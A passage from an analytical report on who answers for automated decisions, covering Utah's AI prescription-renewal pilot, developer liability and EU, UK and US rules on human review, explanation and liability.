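The choice between the two figures could determine whether a pilot passes. Doctronic's original plan listed agreement with doctors as a benchmark but set no pass mark. For newer pilots where AI diagnoses a condition and starts treatment, such as Nolla Health's for mild acne, the office requires at least 95 per cent agreement before doctors can stop reviewing prescriptions in advance. Doctronic would meet that requirement only if the 97 per cent figure were used, rather than the 91. An office that sets a pass mark should therefore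 specify in advance which doctors' opinions count.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal from the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a kidney problem, the software and the doctor could agree and both be wrong. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that its chair, Alan Smith, raised this problem in May. A more informative test would have independent doctors compare a random sample of renewals with the patients' full medical records.

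Slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* report that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with one another, and that an outside evaluation had begun. This is a useful comparison because software shouldn't be expected to agree with doctors more often than they agree among themselves, but it doesn't show what happened to the patients. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months into the pilot the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents but also had no robust evidence of benefits.

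### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They objected that the state had told the board about the agreement only once the system was running. They also argued that every renewal requires a clinical judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works, and warned that without it patients could stay on outdated treatments for months or years.

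State officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They pointed out that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They added that the board's role was advisory and that it should have discussed its letter at a public meeting. The board did so on 21 May, and the members present voted unanimously to ratify the letter and to meet the office about how to regulate such pilots. The board and the office have since set up a joint working group.

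The state had a good reason not to suspend phase 1, since the doctors' approval made it much like an ordinary online prescription service. But that reason doesn't apply to the board's objection to the later phases, which are designed to remove that approval. The board was also right to object that nobody had consulted it before patients began using the service. Outside doctors had reviewed the plan, but the board is the public body responsible for medical standards.

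The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gives a fuller defence, comparing Doctronic with the way prescriptions are usually renewed. In many clinics, a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of requests with little time for each. Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of some drugs without asking the prescriber. It argues that requiring Doctronic to see every patient's full medical record would hold it to a higher standard than these services, and could shut out people who have no regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22 per cent of Utah adults.

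This is the right kind of comparison, but the office admits that it is incomplete. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. Old test results also matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. The office therefore proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, but let them decline. It proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs, such as requiring patients on certain blood thinners to answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days.

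Automating renewals could also remove a reason for patients to see their doctors. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions as an occasion to see patients and check on other health problems. Even if a renewal is correct, the patient could miss an appointment at which a doctor would have noticed something else. The agreement reduces this risk by limiting how many times patients can renew before they see a clinician.

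The pilot was still in phase 1 when Fierce Healthcare described the May results. Its first term ran until October 2026, and the office had to decide on any continuation. On 9 October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots, along with Legion, Nolla and August AI.

### Whose name is on the prescription?

Every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor, which the office says puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order". This is true in phase 1, when a doctor approves each renewal. In phase 3, most renewals would reach the pharmacy without a doctor reading them. The state also promises in the agreement not to discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal was as its named prescriber.

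That promise is fair to the doctor, who would otherwise take the blame for software she didn't control. But it means the patient can learn very little from her name about who made the decision. The patient can still sue, and the company is the more sensible target, since it built the system and decides when to refer a case to a doctor.

Doctronic's terms of service originally made this difficult. They said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for AI renewals. It now says companies in its pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must either insure against it or be able to pay claims themselves.

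Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. But Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet worked out whether the company behind an AI bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. If a patient has to establish the company's responsibility first, she may face a long and expensive case even if the company is insured.

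### When a developer accepts liability

The developer of IDx-DR avoided some of this uncertainty by accepting liability for the software's autonomous diagnoses. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. According to The Next Web, in April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the Food and Drug Administration had authorised in any field of medicine. Primary care clinics use it without a clinician interpreting the images.

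A family doctor may be unable to tell from a retinal photograph whether the software is right, so it would be unfair to make her answer for its diagnosis. The developer chose how to train and test the software, can correct it, and can spread the cost of mistakes across all its customers. Suppose 10,000 tests lead to five successful claims of $100,000 each. The developer would need to charge an extra $50 per test to cover them. If it improved the software and halved the number of claims, it would save $25 per test, which gives it a reason to keep looking for errors.

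A developer's promise to compensate patients should cover only what the developer controls. If a clinic forgets to tell a patient that her test was positive, the clinic is at fault. Compensation also doesn't guarantee an explanation, so the clinic should ask the developer for a second promise, to investigate mistakes and report the results.

A hiring software company would find it harder to make the same commitment. A specialist can examine a patient's eyes and show that IDx-DR was wrong, but a rejected applicant can rarely prove that she would have got the job or done it well. She has usually lost only a chance of the job. A 5 per cent chance of a job that pays $40,000 a year is worth $2,000 in first-year pay, and few people would hire a lawyer to recover that. The company could instead promise that whenever somebody finds a fault that affected an application, it will pay the applicant a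 fixed sum and have the employer reconsider her. If the sum were $2,000 and one fault affected 1,000 applicants, the company would owe $2 million, so it would have a good reason to test the software first.

The software company also has less control over the decision than IDx-DR's developer does. Employers choose what they want in an applicant and may configure the software themselves, as Workday argues in the Mobley case. Liability could be divided the same way. The software company would be liable for faults that no employer asked for, such as losing a page of a CV or changing an applicant's rating when only the name is different. The employer would be liable for its criteria and its cut-off. Sometimes both contribute to the harm, for instance when the software measures "energy" in a way that penalises older people and the employer chose to select for energy. The applicant should then be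 able to claim from either, and the two companies can split the compensation between them.

Companies that sell hiring software have little commercial reason to accept liability for it. A clinic may refuse to buy diagnostic software unless the developer accepts liability, because patients could otherwise sue the clinic. An employer has less reason to insist on the same terms, because rejected applicants aren't its customers, seldom know why they were rejected, and rarely sue.

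## What does the law require?

Applicants depend on the law for a remedy when they can't rely on a company to accept liability voluntarily. Lawmakers have tried four approaches: restricting decisions that software makes alone, requiring a person to oversee the software, giving the people affected a right to an explanation and an appeal, and making somebody liable for the outcome. Most places combine several of these approaches, each of which rests on a different moral argument.

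### Restricting decisions by software alone

In 1978 France barred its courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assessed a person's behaviour. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea to other decisions, and it has been in Article 22 of the GDPR since 2018. The moral argument is that no one's life should change because of a decision that no person has considered or will answer for. Article 22 is therefore a legal version of the right to a human decision.

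According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), the article applies only to decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and that have a legal effect on somebody or affect them about as seriously. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of decisions with similarly serious effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention.

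An organisation may still let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2017 Europe's data protection authorities advised that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. An employer therefore can't avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve every rejection. But if the review is meaningful, the article doesn't apply. Suppose two employers each use software that rejects 380 of 400 applicants. The first has no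 reviewer, so it needs one of the three justifications, and if it relies on a contract or consent, it must offer all 380 human review. The second has a recruiter who spends a minute on each rejection and reverses four. If a regulator accepts that review as meaningful, the other 376 have no right under Article 22 to contest the result, even though nearly as many of the software's rejections stood as at the first employer.

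The Court of Justice of the European Union closed a related loophole in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, scores how likely people are to repay their debts. When a person who was refused a loan asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might not get an explanation from anyone, because the bureau could deny making the decision and the lender might not know how the bureau had calculated the score. Workday makes a similar argument about its customers in the Mobley case, and Judge Lin likewise looked at what the software does rather than at who formally decides.

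The ruling leaves open how much a lender must rely on a score to draw strongly on it. A lender that refuses everyone below a certain score clearly does, but the answer is less clear for one that interviews low scorers and accepts one in ten of them.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU rules on data and technology. The current article gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with exceptions. The Commission's version would instead have allowed such decisions under certain conditions. An organisation could also have relied on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) repeats the Commission's reasoning that the changes would give greater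 legal certainty.

The change to the contract exception matters more than the change of wording. At present, the authorities don't accept that automation is necessary if the organisation has an effective and less intrusive alternative. They say it may be necessary for an employer with tens of thousands of applications. A firm with 400 could hardly claim this, since a recruiter who spent three minutes on each would finish in 20 hours. Under the Commission's version, the fact that a recruiter could do the work would no longer have counted against the firm.

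The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and of the Council, which represents the member states' governments. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found that the Council's first compromise text appeared to have removed the Article 22 changes. A milder version of the changes returned in April, which the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes as preserving "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". But the accompanying recital kept the Commission's point about contracts. A recital is an explanatory passage that guides courts but does not bind them as an article does. The May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The recital adds that the possibility of a human decision "does not prevent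 the controller from taking the decision by solely automated processing".

This compromise would keep the form of Article 22 while giving the firm with 400 applications much of what the Commission had offered it. The firm would still have to show that the decision was necessary for a contract and offer rejected applicants human intervention. A court might give the recital little weight. But if the firm no longer had to explain why its recruiter couldn't do the work, it could rely on the contract exception much more easily.

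Ambassadors examined a text on 7 October 2026 without adopting it, and agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data and supported new rules on cookies, sensitive data in AI training and the reporting of cyber incidents. White's summary doesn't mention Article 22, so the May draft is evidence of the governments' thinking on that article, but the final wording may differ.

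The existing Article 22 remains the law until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, and they can't start negotiating until Parliament has its own position. On 25 October, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Parliament had no position and that the file had attracted more than 1,000 amendments. EU leaders had called in March for agreement on all such packages before the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, has said that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (Duball, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, 23 November).

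### Britain's more permissive rule

Britain has already relaxed its rules more than the Commission proposed. Since 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation no longer needs a contract, consent or special legal authority to let software make a significant decision alone, unless the decision relies on sensitive data. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement.

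The British rule puts more of the burden on the people affected. If an EU employer has no valid justification for its automated rejections, all of them are unlawful, and a regulator can act even if nobody complains. If a British employer's software rejects 380 applicants and 19 of them ask for human review, the other 361 rejections stand.

On the other hand, the British rule encourages employers to be honest about who or what makes the decision. An EU employer has a reason to present a recruiter as the decision-maker, even if she does very little, because her involvement may take the decision outside Article 22. A British employer can admit that software decides and still comply with the law. If the employer tells applicants this clearly, they at least know what they are contesting.

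### Requiring a person to oversee the software

The EU's AI Act takes the second approach. Its moral argument is that anyone who exposes people to a risky system owes them protection from its errors, including oversight by a competent person who can notice an error and stop it. The Act's strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used to recruit staff, judge creditworthiness or decide who gets public benefits.

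Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They should also stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires the organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt the police and border authorities.

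Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 14 covers software that only advises, so an employer can't avoid it by giving the final decision to a recruiter. But Green's finding that people often fail to catch an algorithm's errors applies here too, and Article 14 doesn't require a benefits office to test whether its officers catch them. An office might train its officers, give them an override button and believe that it had complied, even if they missed most errors.

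These duties don't apply yet. A separate part of the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety rules, such as many medical devices.

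California has a narrower rule for health insurance. Since January 2025, an insurer's software may not deny, delay or change a patient's care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may make that judgement. Any software the insurer uses to help must use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about groups.

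The restriction applies only to decisions that go against the patient, so it needn't slow down approvals. This makes sense because a wrongful denial can leave somebody untreated, while a wrongful approval mainly costs the insurer money. The restriction also avoids arguments about whether a decision was "solely" automated, because a professional has to make every denial. But the professional may barely look at the file, and the patient can't tell from the denial letter whether that happened.

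American courts have mostly relied on judges to oversee the use of risk scores. Eric Loomis, the defendant in *State v. Loomis* (2016), pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Loomis argued that this violated due process because he couldn't examine how the tool worked and because it based his scores on the behaviour of groups.

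The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge but barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Any report containing a score must carry a written warning that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores rest on group data, that some studies have questioned whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

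The warning gives a judge good reasons to distrust COMPAS in general, but no way to tell whether the score in front of her is too high. If she discounts only the scores that seem wrong, she is relying on the same impressions that the scores were supposed to improve.

### Requiring explanation and appeal

Some laws give rights to the person affected by a decision, whether a human or an algorithm made it. The moral argument for these rights is that people subject to someone else's power should get reasons they can check and answer.

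The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions, and the EU court clarified the phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the credit agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand how it had used her data. A complicated formula doesn't meet this standard, but it may be enough to show how different data would have changed the result, for example that a customer would have passed with one missed payment instead of three.

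The court also limited trade secrecy. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret has to give the information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. In Loomis's case, the company behind COMPAS kept its weighting of the factors secret, and the Wisconsin court thought it sufficient that he could check the answers and records on which his score was based. He could have found a false entry in his criminal record, but not an unreasonable weight given to a true one. The European approach is better because somebody independent sees the method even if the person affected doesn't. Courts can also apply it quickly. According to Rijo, an Austrian court followed the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

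Article 86 of the AI Act will extend the right to an explanation to decisions that people make with an algorithm's help. Someone who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This would help the 376 applicants whose rejections a recruiter reviewed. The article covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, so applicants probably can't rely on it before the postponed rules for those systems apply. It also gives them no right to have anyone reconsider the decision. An applicant might learn that the software didn't count her ten years' experience because it misread a date, and still depend on the employer's goodwill or another law to correct the mistake.

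From 1 January 2027, businesses must follow rules on automated decisions set by California's privacy regulator. The rules cover significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, education and healthcare. A business must notify people before using the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision about them, and in principle let them opt out.

The rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They are more precise than Article 22 about what a human must do to keep the rules from applying. The person must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who sees only a match rating and a "reject" button would not meet these requirements.

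The opt-out has wide exceptions, though. A business needn't offer it if people can appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. An employer can also refuse it to applicants if its hiring software only assesses their ability to do the job, works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An applicant may therefore get a notice and an explanation, but neither an opt-out nor an appeal. Because outsiders can rarely check whether hiring software works, the employer will usually be the first to decide whether it qualifies for the exemption.

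### Making somebody liable

The fourth approach leaves organisations freer to choose how they decide, but makes them pay for the harm that results. The moral argument for it is that whoever profits from a system and can improve it should bear the cost of its mistakes. Liability doesn't depend on whether a person reviewed the decision, so an organisation gains nothing by adding a token reviewer.

Under the GDPR, regulators can fine a company that breaches Article 22 up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and people can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss. Both apply only if the organisation broke the rules, so an applicant whom lawful software wrongly rejected has no claim based on the mistake alone.

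The EU is introducing stricter liability for physical harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A patient injured by defective diagnostic software won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, a court may presume there was one. But the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not a lost chance of a job. A second EU proposal would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, including discrimination, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

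In the United States, rejected applicants rely mainly on anti-discrimination law, and *Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether that law covers software vendors. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required both developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. People who received an unfavourable decision were to get the reasons, a chance to correct false data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the Act, so a rejected applicant couldn't have sued under it. In 2025, after businesses complained about the cost of complying, legislators postponed the Act's start from February to 30 June 2026.

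Colorado's Act combined all the approaches except a ban on decisions by software alone. That combination is sensible for hiring, where applicants need reasons and an appeal more than they need a recruiter to glance at every file. But relying on the attorney general alone to enforce the Act was a serious weakness. An attorney general with a small staff can pursue only a few large companies, and a company that expects no investigation has less reason to take care.

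### Can requiring a human cost lives?

The legal scholar Orly Lobel argues for a right to automation where it outperforms people, and objects that requiring human involvement can cause deaths when the automated system is safer. Suppose software can detect bleeding on brain scans within a minute, and a hospital treats 1,000 patients with such bleeding each year. The software correctly flags 950 of them and could call a surgeon automatically. But suppose the law requires a radiologist to confirm each flag first, which takes half an hour on average, and radiologists wrongly dismiss 19 of the correct flags. If the delay kills one in 100 of the other 931 patients, about nine people die. If a third of the 19 also die because they aren't treated in time, the rule causes about 15 deaths a year. The rule would also spare surgeons some false alarms, but that might not make up for the deaths.

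A partial solution is to require a person for only one of the two possible decisions, as California does with insurers. The hospital could let software call the surgeon but require a radiologist to look at the scan before anybody sends the patient home, because a missed diagnosis may be fatal, while a false alarm wastes a surgeon's time.

This doesn't fully answer Lobel, because software may also become better than doctors at deciding who is healthy. A radiologist who had to confirm every normal scan might then add mistakes, or have less time for patients who needed her. The best reply is that the law can require human involvement by default and remove the requirement when good evidence shows it does more harm than good. European law already allows some flexibility. Article 22 lets national legislators authorise particular automated decisions, and the AI Act requires oversight to match the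 system's risks and autonomy, which needn't mean that a person approves every output.

Lobel could answer that patients will die while researchers collect the evidence. That is true if the software turns out to be safer, but the default will have saved lives if the software is more dangerous. Lawmakers can reduce the harm from waiting by permitting controlled trials and setting a date to review the requirement.

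The objection is much weaker outside medicine and safety. An employer can't count its mistakes the way a hospital can eventually count deaths under each arrangement, because it never sees how the applicants it rejected would have performed (the selective labels problem). Even if the software were better on average, letting a rejected applicant ask a recruiter to reread her CV would take a few minutes and put nobody's life at risk.
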